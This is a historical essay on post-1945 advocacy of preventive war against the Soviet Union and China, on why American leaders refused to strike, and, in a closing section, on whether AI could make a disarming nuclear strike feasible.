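Curtis LeMay ran Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, from 1948 to 1957, and would have led any attack. He saw the bomber as a deterrent and called long-range nuclear air power the key to peace. According to Cillessen, he would also have supported a nuclear ultimatum until the mid-1950s, while the United States still had nuclear supremacy. The Soviet Union would have had to leave Eastern Europe and stop its aggression by a set date, or face nuclear attack. This is Cillessen's summary of what LeMay would have backed, which is weaker evidence than a memorandum in which LeMay recommended the ultimatum to a president would be.

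Two other episodes are not evidence that LeMay advocated preventive war, though they can make it look as if he did. On 30 June 1950, five days after the Korean War began, he asked Vandenberg to give General Whitehead authority to launch the command's war plan if Washington had been destroyed and no national leader could give directions. This was a request for predelegated authority to retaliate after an attack. Vandenberg refused it in February 1951.

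The other is a briefing of March 1954, when about thirty officers visited LeMay's headquarters and saw charts of the "optimum plan". MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, describes 735 bombers approaching from many directions to hit the Soviet early-warning screen simultaneously, then flying on to destroy airfields and cities. Some visitors were taken aback. But a plan like this could have served for retaliation, pre-emption or an unprovoked attack, and we can't tell from the charts alone which LeMay had in mind.

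LeMay also wrote, after he retired, that any arms race with the Soviet Union "would act to our benefit", because a free economy would outproduce a planned one. This view fits badly with the case for preventive war. Someone who expects to win the race has less reason to fear waiting, though he could still fear the damage that even a losing rival might do.

The most elaborate scheme was Project Control, a study that Colonel Raymond Sleeper and his associates worked on in 1953 and 1954. It had two phases. In the "Persuasion" phase, American aircraft would fly over the Soviet Union as a show of force, to make the Soviets withdraw from Eastern Europe and accept an independent, united Germany, among other things. If that failed, the air force would move to "Pressure", which ultimately meant a "strategic atomic offensive" against military targets in Russia. Sleeper wanted to use air power for more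 than deterrence because he thought it could give the United States a say in what the Soviet government did.

This was formally a conditional threat, since the Soviet Union could avoid the bombing by yielding, but few people could have expected it to agree to demands that it give up the territory it had gained in the Second World War. Flying military aircraft over a country is also already a use of force. Soviet fighters would presumably have tried to shoot the aircraft down, and the war might have started during the phase meant to avoid it.

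Sleeper knew he was proposing something most people would call aggression, and he urged them to redefine that word along with "self-defense". He also argued that the United States must be willing to strike first rather than accept a bloodless defeat, since there were "certainly worse things than physical extinction". This is very different from the usual argument for preventive war, which compares the deaths in a war now with the deaths in a worse war later.

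Cillessen reports that Sleeper's team presented the plan widely at the Air University and in Washington, though never in public. It did not become a war plan, and by the end of 1954 President Eisenhower had effectively ruled out preventive war.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is a surprising name on the list, because people now remember him as a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He had never opposed all wars, and had supported the one against Hitler. After 1945 he wanted a world government with enough armed force to stop nations from fighting, and he saw Stalin's Soviet Union as the main obstacle to it. He also thought he had been wrong to favour appeasing Germany in the 1930s, and concluded that giving way to Moscow would only invite larger demands.

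Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, counts more than a dozen public statements by Russell on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. His private letters began earlier. On 1 September 1945 he told his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire based on the atomic bomb, could save the world. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short review of William Poundstone's book of that name, replaces those words with an ellipsis, so Russell seems to recommend the war.

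Russell set out his own proposal that October in the magazine *Cavalcade*. He wanted the United States and its allies to form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after time to think, he considered war justified, provided that it could be won without exhausting the victors, that the confederation was democratic and that the aim was to make future wars less likely. He added that "a casus belli [occasion for war] would not be difficult to find". He conceded that all this might be utopian. His fallback was for the United States to keep its atomic monopoly for the time being and protect any country that allied with it and gave up making atomic bombs, an arrangement similar to what NATO later became.

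In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Russell then tied his demand mainly to that plan. In December 1947 he told an audience at the Royal Empire Society that the West could build an alliance strong enough to say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think the Soviets would give in.

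Russell became gloomier in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In March he again favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war, but offered no opinion on whether the threat would work. In "The Outlook for Mankind", an article published that spring, he ranked the outcomes he thought possible. His first choice was a division of the world in which neither side interfered with the other, and his second was "a war soon, ending in an American victory". He thought the division unlikely and said he expected a war, but still wanted the West to do all it could to make the Soviets afraid of one.

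Russell's harshest statement is in a letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California. He wrote that "Communism must be wiped out" and that war would be worthwhile even if Western Europe were lost to civilisation for centuries. "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," he added, though he hoped he was wrong. But he thought it would be an immeasurable benefit if waiting made the West able to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy.

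Russell caused the public row with a statement at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. In his talk, he urged the West to strengthen its alliance and hope that the Russians would see they could not win a war. When a questioner asked about Britain's chances in another war, Russell replied that "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there were three possibilities: war before the Soviets had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He thought submission was unthinkable and the choice between the two wars was clear. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered decades later that Russell had called for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the "if".

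Scholars have long disagreed about how to describe Russell's position. Douglas Lackey, as Perkins quotes him, thought that in the *Cavalcade* article the difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war "virtually dissolves", because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its sovereignty to avoid attack. Perkins considers this reading coarse, since the Soviets would have lost the right to arm themselves and make war but could have kept socialism. He also distinguishes a threat the Soviets would probably have yielded to from one they would probably have refused. On his account, Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was a threat he expected to work. Russell backed a threat he expected to fail only in the letter to Marseille, and he never publicly urged an attack without conditions.

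Blitz rejects the label of preventive war altogether. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Blitz argues that Russell likewise wanted Soviet agreement, however likely the Soviets were to refuse.

The analogy is only partly right, because it leaves out what happens when the suspect stays silent. Russell addressed this in a 1959 television interview. "You can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called," he said, and he agreed that it might have been necessary to go to war. He was therefore not bluffing, and Perkins's description fits the evidence better than Blitz's. The *Cavalcade* remark about finding an occasion for war makes Blitz's even harder to accept. Blitz replies that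 the letter to Marseille was a private outburst written in a tense period over Berlin, not policy. But a private letter may show what someone really expected better than a speech does.

Blitz finds a weakness in Russell's plan. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that threats could make it too hard for the Soviet government to back down, even when that was the sensible choice. Russell's whole policy depended on the Soviets yielding to threats, and he seems never to have answered Kennan. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed starting one without the Soviets and letting them join later. Russell thought this would leave the main obstacle in place.

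Russell later gave conflicting accounts of what he had said. In 1948 he denied having urged immediate war, which was accurate. In his Nobel lecture of 1950 he joked that anyone found advocating a preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he told the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped to get Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan by threats. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". But when an interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he replied that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He explained his earlier denial by saying he had completely forgotten ever favouring a policy of threats. In his autobiography he admitted to only two such statements, both from 1948.

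The biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk think the denials were meant to hide an embarrassing past. That is hard to reconcile with Russell's 1951 letter, in which he admitted the threats in print. Perkins argues that the denials were correct if "preventive war" meant an unconditional attack, and that the later confessions are less accurate. He suspects that Russell confessed to the milder policy to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille, which Marseille had published in 1954. Blitz thinks that Russell, worn down by repeated questions, began to accept his critics' words. Both explanations are guesses about motive. Russell's claim to have forgotten everything is the least believable part, because when he denied the story in a 1953 letter, he referred readers to the 1951 letter.

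### Von Neumann and Szilard

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and worked on the atomic bomb, made the most quoted statement in favour of preventive war: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if someone proposed five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

The remark comes from *Passing of a Great Mind*, von Neumann's obituary in *Life* magazine of 25 February 1957 (Blair, 1957). Blair writes that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950 but does not name anyone who heard it. American Heritage says that *Life* quoted him in 1950, which dates publication seven years too early and suggests that he made the remark to the press and let it stand. It was published after his death, when he could no longer correct it or explain how seriously he had meant it. It is phrased as a joke, and taken alone it could even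 be a rhetorical point about where the argument for attacking early leads.

The rest of the obituary makes that reading unlikely. Blair reports that after Germany and Japan were defeated, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had their own. Blair also calls von Neumann one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war. He admired von Neumann and had no evident reason to invent this, so it is reasonable to count von Neumann as an advocate. But the evidence is one journalist's account, which is much weaker than the evidence for Russell, whose own articles and letters survive.

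The two proposals that Blair attributes to von Neumann had different aims. An attack in 1946 would have been meant to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. By 1950 it had tested one, so an attack could only have stopped its arsenal from growing. Neither proposal offered the Soviets terms they could accept to avoid attack, which is why Blitz contrasts von Neumann with Russell. Poundstone, whom Blitz cites, sees only a difference of degree between the two men.

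According to Blair, von Neumann held this view because he thought that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable, but could not come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. The American Heritage review comes close to saying that game theory led him to it, but Russell's reasoning was similar and didn't rely on game theory. Von Neumann's later work on the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles doesn't show whether he wanted preventive war, since anyone who believed in deterrence could have done the same work.

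The physicist Leo Szilard probably did not support preventive war. Jules Lobel, a law professor, listed him among its supporters, together with Russell, von Neumann and John Williams, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. Lobel relied on *History and Strategy*, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. When an online article repeated the claim about Szilard, Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for decades, objected that it was completely false. He had checked Trachtenberg's references and thought Trachtenberg had misunderstood them.

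The article's author found that the claim seemed to rest on people's recollections and on a 1944 letter from Szilard to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. Szilard argued in the letter that there could be no peace if two powers had atomic bombs, unless they formed a permanent political union. Strict control of all deposits, presumably of uranium, would therefore be essential, "if necessary by force". He wrote this before anyone had tested a bomb. Szilard may have been willing to see soldiers seize a mine, but the passage names no country to attack and does not call for using atomic weapons to seize anything. The author judged the passage too ambiguous to support the claim and preferred to drop Szilard's name.

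### How widespread the idea was

It helps to sort the proposals by what would have set off the attack:

| Who | When | Addressed to | What would have triggered an attack | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1945–48 | The public | Soviet refusal of international control | Conditional threat |
| Von Neumann | Late 1940s and 1950 | Not recorded | Nothing further | Preventive |
| Crossroads board | December 1947 | Joint Chiefs and president | An "incipient" attack, still to be defined | Pre-emptive or preventive |
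| Ofstie | April 1948 | Navy General Board | Nothing further | Preventive |
| Matthews | August 1950 | The public | Failure to cooperate for peace | Vague conditional threat |
| Anderson | 1947–50 | Students, then a reporter | A president's order | Preventive |
| LeMay | Until the mid-1950s | Not recorded | Soviet refusal to leave Eastern Europe | Conditional threat |
| Project Control | 1953–54 | Air force and Washington officials | Failure of "Persuasion" | Conditional threat |

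Half of these are threats that the Soviet Union could in theory have escaped by accepting terms. Only Ofstie, Anderson and von Neumann wanted an attack whatever the Soviets did next, and the evidence for two of them comes from brief second-hand summaries. How common the idea looks therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts conditional threats and second-hand accounts.

Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, wrote in 1959 that preventive war had been a "live issue" before 1950 only among "a very small but earnest minority of American citizens". *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, also names Winston Churchill among those who voiced the logic of preventive war, but concludes that the advocacy "never got a serious hearing".

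Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than that. He first made the argument in an article, "A Wasting Asset", in the late 1980s, about the time that Buhite and Hamel (1990) took up the same question in *War for Peace*. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses a later book in which he admits that his research had proved him wrong about how common preventive motives were. That gives his view some weight, since he did not set out to prove it. But Richard Betts, one of the reviewers, objects that Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war.

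The objection matters for this period because pre-emption was close to official doctrine. Trachtenberg himself writes that NATO strategy under Eisenhower put great emphasis "on extremely rapid, and indeed on preemptive action". If everyone who wanted to strike first once war looked certain is counted as an advocate of preventive war, the label covers much of the American high command. The same problem affects Perkins's statement that the Pentagon advocated preventive war from 1946 to 1950. He bases it on secret plans such as Broiler, which show how the United States would have fought a war but not that anyone had recommended starting one.

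Support in opinion polls for using the atomic bomb first is also easy to mistake for support for preventive war. In February 1951 Gallup found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to use the bomb first if it were in an all-out war with Russia. People could hold that view and still oppose starting such a war.

The public record may also understate support for preventive war. Gentile notes that American leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first offended a strong national ideal. Truman recalled in his memoirs that many in the military had favoured it. Anderson's career also gave other officers a reason to keep quiet, since he had taught his doctrine for three years before losing his post the day after a newspaper printed it. Three years later, Sleeper could brief generals and officials on an atomic ultimatum as long as he did so in private.

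## Why governments refused to strike

American leaders considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and later on China, and decided against both. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat raised the idea of striking China, but the Soviet Union did not attack either. For several years after Hiroshima, however, the United States could not have carried out the attack that advocates of preventive war had in mind, even if its leaders had wanted to.

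### What the United States could have done

President Truman would not tell even his military planners exactly how many atomic bombs the country had. As a result, as Njolstad recounts in *In Search of Superiority* (1994), several war plans named far more targets than there were bombs. Figures that the Department of Energy (1993) released decades later show how small the early stockpile was:

| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 | 1954 |
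|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warheads | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 | 438 | 841 | 1,169 | 1,703 |

In 1947 American plans called for attacks on some twenty Soviet cities, but the United States had only thirteen bombs. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and a civilian commission held the parts. Bombers were also scarce. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, 60 were modified to carry atomic bombs in late 1948, and their crews would have needed five or six days to get ready, collect their bombs and fly to a forward base. By the middle of 1950 the air force had more than 250 such aircraft.

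In October 1948 the secretary of defence asked what an atomic offensive would achieve. Six officers, two from each service, answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), known as the Harmon Report. They examined a plan to attack seventy urban areas in about thirty days, and expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The attack could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million.

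The committee thought the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. It expected the bombing to confirm the government's propaganda for most Soviet people and increase their will to fight. The attack would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow the army later. These predictions assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the committee had orders to leave the chances of delivery to another study.

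The committee called the advantages of using atomic weapons early "transcending" and wanted as many ready as possible. Army and navy officers had an interest in showing that bombers could not win a war alone, but the two air force members signed the same conclusions. The Joint Chiefs generally agreed, though they expected heavier damage to the oil industry and thought nobody could firmly predict how the Soviet public would react.

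The plan assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war. A surprise attack might have got more bombers through, but it would still have left the Soviet army close to a weakly defended Western Europe. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December. The Chiefs expected to lose most of the continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as the Allies had after 1942. Anyone comparing a preventive attack with a later war therefore had to count all the deaths from a third world war in Europe, which would have gone well beyond the 2.7 million Soviet dead.

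The American position improved quickly after that. By the end of 1952 the stockpile included bombs about ten times as powerful as the early ones, and the air force was getting jet bombers. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its second and third bombs until the end of 1949. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group that compiled nuclear statistics, later estimated that the Soviets had about 5 warheads in 1950 and 150 in 1954. Until 1948 the United States could not have fought the war the advocates wanted. From 1949 to 1951 it could have started such a war, but with little hope of ending it quickly. By 1953 it could probably have wrecked the Soviet Union as an industrial state, though at the risk of losing Western Europe and perhaps some American cities. The refusals of those later years are therefore the best evidence of what leaders were unwilling to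 do.

### Truman's refusal

In April 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test, a group of State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze set out the US government's options in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. It considered continuing as before, isolation, war and a rapid build-up, and recommended the build-up. *NSC 68* rejected preventive war even though it accepted the premise that such a war depends on, predicting that Soviet forces would be strong enough for a devastating surprise attack by 1954 or 1955.

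The paper's military argument follows the Harmon Report. An atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but it would probably not force surrender, and the Soviet army could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. According to the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs thought Soviet forces were ready to overrun nearly all of Western Europe if war came that year. A long struggle would then destroy the free societies the United States was trying to protect.

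NSC-68's second argument against a surprise attack applied even if the United States won. Such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had honestly tried to avoid it. Even after a victory, it would be hard to build an international order that others accepted. NSC-68 argued that these considerations were no less weighty for being impossible to measure, and that they ruled out any attack except a counterblow against one already on its way or about to come, an exception that allowed pre-emption.

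Truman took the same position in public. On 1 September 1950, a week after his navy secretary had called for a war to compel cooperation, he said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. He wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". In his farewell address of January 1953, he mentioned letters that asked why he didn't issue an ultimatum, drop the bomb and get it over with. He answered that Americans "are not made that way". He reminded anyone who still thought bad means might bring good ends just this once that other countries were learning to make the weapon too, and that a third world war might destroy American society as well.

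Truman was less steady in private. In January 1952, with the Korean armistice talks stalled, he wrote a note to himself sketching a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow that would have led to all-out war and the destruction of a list of Soviet and Chinese cities. The note is a reason not to treat his public statements as a full record of his thinking, but he wrote it in a bad moment and never acted on it.

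Truman's conduct in Korea is better evidence. In November 1950, a remark he made at a press conference suggested that he might use the bomb there, and the British prime minister flew to Washington for reassurance. According to Holloway, Truman never seriously considered using it. Officials who studied the question found few good targets on the battlefield. They feared that bombing Manchuria or Chinese cities would widen the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed. If the government would not use the bomb in a war it was already fighting, it was very unlikely to start a new war with a nuclear attack.

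### Eisenhower's private doubts

President Eisenhower's refusal is harder to explain, because he had more bombs than Truman and was less reluctant to use them. In March 1953 he told the National Security Council that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. That September he sent John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, a memorandum about the cost of staying permanently ready to retaliate. If the contest went on indefinitely, he wrote, the expense would drive the country either into war or into some form of dictatorship. The United States might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment".

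Eisenhower did not recommend a war, but he raised the same question that advocates of preventive war had been asking, and he did so on moral grounds. His question also resembles Powell's argument that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would cost too much. The defence policy Eisenhower adopted the next month may have weakened this argument. It relied on nuclear retaliation instead of large conventional forces, partly to save money, so permanent deterrence became easier to afford.

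In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before it had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded. In June, Eisenhower asked a meeting of senior officers what they would do with a victory. He said they would have a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications, full of starving people. By the end of the year, his officials had drafted a basic statement of national security policy which said that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Eisenhower approved it in January 1955.

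The rejection did not cover every first use of nuclear weapons. A White House (1954) memorandum of 8 December records Eisenhower insisting that, if American troops were to stay in Europe, the United States must remain free to use atomic weapons first when an enemy threatened them. His allies were uneasy even about this. A year earlier, Dulles noted, Winston Churchill and Anthony Eden had warned against answering an attack instantly with atomic weapons, because most of the world might find it morally repellent. They would hardly have supported an unprovoked atomic attack.

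### China, 1960 to 1964

China was a much weaker opponent. It had no nuclear weapons and no means of reaching the United States, and a strike could target a handful of plants instead of seventy cities. If American leaders had been restrained only by poor odds against a strong enemy, they should have been more willing to attack China.

President Kennedy was interested in destroying China's nuclear plants. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, told an interviewer in 1964 that Kennedy used to wonder aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to do it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show that officials went much further, and that Bundy himself was central to the effort.

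Most of the options did not involve nuclear weapons:

| Option | When officials studied it | Nuclear? |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration, sabotage or invasion by Taiwan's forces | April 1963 | No |
| Naval blockade | April 1963 | No |
| South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border | April 1963 | No |
| Air attack on the nuclear plants with ordinary bombs | April to December 1963 | No |
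| One tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target | April 1963 | Yes |
| Joint American and Soviet air strikes | June 1963 | Not stated |
| Commandos from Taiwan landed by air | September 1963 to 1964 | No |
| Nuclear attack on the same plants | Proposed December 1963 | Yes |

The April options come from a study by the Joint Chiefs. Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, had asked them how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises the study's options as ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack. Curtis LeMay signed the covering memorandum, which called overt force "unrealistic" because China might break any agreement it signed under threat, and a unilateral attack risked retaliation and escalation. With Soviet cooperation, an attack might lead to a quick Chinese surrender instead of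 escalation.

The idea of a nuclear attack came up again in December. The Chiefs had finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed considering nuclear weapons for the same targets. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that civilian officials ignored the suggestion.

The civilians sought Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. In May 1963 Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to a private exchange of views on China, but Dobrynin changed the subject to American plans for sharing nuclear weapons with NATO. In July Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained because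 countries without them shouted loudest. He may have believed this, but he also had a political reason to say it. The two communist governments were already quarrelling bitterly, and a leak about joint action with Washington would have damaged him throughout the communist world.

Taiwan was willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, came to Washington and proposed landing commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou, and whether the Chinese would shoot down their planes. He had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier and did not want another operation based more on hope than on realism. But he did not rule the idea out, and the CIA and Taiwan set up a group to study it.

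Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. He reasoned that China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory were under serious attack, because American weapons could reach China and Chinese weapons could not reach America. He took the political effects more seriously, since neighbouring countries might feel pressure to accommodate China. He wanted the United States to reassure them and keep enough conventional forces in the region to respond without nuclear weapons.

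In a second study, finished in April 1964, he examined the attack itself. An American air raid would take too many flights, Taiwan could not mount one alone, and the CIA had no suitable agents near the plants. A hundred-man team from Taiwan might do great damage without completely destroying a plant. American intelligence might also have missed some of the targets. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson did see benefits, mainly that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he concluded that the Chinese capability did not justify actions with "great political costs or high military risks" (quoted in Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

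Some officials disagreed. Bundy thought a summary of Johnson's views played down the political consequences. George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that losing two or three cities would hurt the United States far more than Johnson allowed. In October 1964 a Pentagon office projected that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Burr treats this as an outlier because analysts at the RAND Corporation and in State Department intelligence expected China to be cautious.

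On 15 September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, met the secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA. They preferred to let China test a bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They left open the option of attacking if war broke out for other reasons, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about acting together. President Lyndon Johnson agreed that day. Ten days later Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb more or less for granted, which ended the prospect of joint action. China tested one on 16 October.

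The test showed how little the planners had known. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and had mistaken a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb fuel in January 1964, and Chinese workers had assembled a device by 19 August. If the United States had bombed every plant on its list the day after the September meeting, it might not have stopped even the first test.

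### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later the two governments reversed roles. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and again that summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and probably had a few dozen weapons, so an attack would have had to destroy those weapons as well as stop China from making more.

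President Nixon had already told his advisers that it would be against American interests to let the Soviet Union crush China. The director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign communist parties about a strike. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States did not want to exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it became a massive breach of the peace. Richardson did not promise to defend China, but he denied Moscow the kind of approval that Kennedy had once sought from Khrushchev. Burr and Richelson note that the journalist Patrick Tyler has since argued that Nixon seriously considered tacit support for a Soviet attack. If he did, the American response was less firm than it looked.

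Nobody has established that the Soviet leaders meant to attack. Davydov's question may have been part of a campaign to frighten China into negotiating. If so, the campaign had some success, because the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September and border talks began in October. The episode therefore does not show whether American disapproval stopped a strike, and it is weak evidence about what restrains a government that has decided to launch one.

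### Which explanation fits

Doubt about the threat is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack China, but a poor one for why it did not attack the Soviet Union. Robert Johnson persuaded much of the government that the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. President Johnson's decision is consistent with that view, although nobody knows how much of the analysis he read. But the National Security Council's paper described the Soviet threat as growing fast and still rejected preventive war.

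Allied opposition was a stronger restraint in the Soviet case than in the Chinese one. Western Europe would have been the battlefield in a war with the Soviet Union, and its governments' opposition mattered to both Truman and Eisenhower. In the Chinese case, Taiwan, the ally most directly concerned, was asking for an attack, and Kennedy and Johnson wanted the consent of the Soviet Union, their main enemy.

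Moral objections were prominent in Truman's statements and Ridgway's protest, and there is no good reason to doubt that they were sincere. The 1950 paper lists moral objections separately from the military arguments and treats them as sufficient. They are much harder to find in the papers on China. Robert Johnson expected critics to accuse the United States of racism and of refusing to accept China as a power, but he treated these accusations as political drawbacks. Officials may have discussed a raid on a few remote plants so freely because it would have killed far fewer people than an atomic offensive against cities. Leaders never had to decide whether to reject a strike on moral grounds alone when they otherwise expected it to work, so the record does not show whether moral objections would have been enough to stop one.

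Fear of a long war was strongest before 1952, when planners expected to refight the Second World War, but it persisted afterward. Eisenhower assumed that the United States would win when he asked what to do with a ruined Soviet Union. President Johnson was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep the fighting in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Burr and Richelson think his aversion to such a confrontation mattered most, though they accept that the election made restraint more attractive.

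The explanation that best fits both American cases is that officials doubted a strike would remove the danger without unacceptable consequences. The Harmon committee expected the Soviet Union to be damaged but undefeated, and Robert Johnson expected China to resume its programme underground. This is also the least reassuring explanation, because better weapons and intelligence could remove that doubt. Kennedy, who died before Robert Johnson finished his study of an attack, kept looking for a low-risk, deniable option and a willing partner, and he might have acted if he had found them.

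### What the long peace does and does not prove

The third world war that the advocates expected did not come, and nuclear-armed China did not set out to conquer its neighbours. This is strong evidence that the advocates reasoned badly only if they were confident in their forecasts.

Suppose that in 1950 a fair-minded observer thinks it equally likely that the sceptics or the advocates are right. The sceptics put the chance of a great war over the next forty years at 10 per cent, and the advocates put it at 50. Forty years of peace then has a probability of 0.9 if the sceptics are right and 0.5 if the advocates are. The observer's confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50 per cent to

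$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

That is a modest gain, but if the advocates had put the chance of war at 95 per cent, the same peace would raise confidence in the sceptics to $0.9/(0.9+0.05)$, or about 95 per cent. So the long peace is strong evidence against a view like von Neumann's, and much weaker evidence against the view that war was about as likely as not. Blair's obituary quotes von Neumann as saying that war with the Russians was a question of when and not whether.

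The peace is also not direct evidence of what a strike would have done, because nobody carried one out. The best evidence is what officials could know at the time, and on that evidence the advocates' case looks weaker. General Anderson offered to destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week, more than a year after the Harmon Report had found that a month of atomic bombing would not end a war. Russell's condition was that the victors should not exhaust themselves, which was unlikely under the war plans of 1949.

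Restraint also had drawbacks. Officials who wanted to stop the Chinese bomb worried that India would follow, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. An attack on China's program might have delayed India's test, or it might have led every threatened government to build its bombs faster and hide them better.

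## Whether AI could make a disarming strike possible

The American officials who considered striking the Soviet Union or China doubted that a strike would remove the danger. Anyone planning a disarming strike today would have the same doubt. AI could reduce that doubt by finding hidden weapons, or by making sensors and interceptors cheap enough to build in enormous numbers.

### Near-certainty and falling costs

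Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue in their interview with 80,000 Hours that deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, without a rehearsal, and would want to be nearly certain of success before starting. The defender only has to create enough doubt to remove that certainty, often with measures as simple as netting and decoys.

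In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. He thinks the attacker's tasks have always been physically possible but far too expensive at the necessary scale, and he expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays to add a weapon with what the other pays to cancel it. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, the side building interceptors spends ten times as much as its rival. Pimpale imagines AI cutting the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars while the rival, which lacks the same AI, still pays 1 million for a missile. The side building interceptors would then have the cost advantage, and the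 rival could no longer save itself by building more missiles. But this example requires a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

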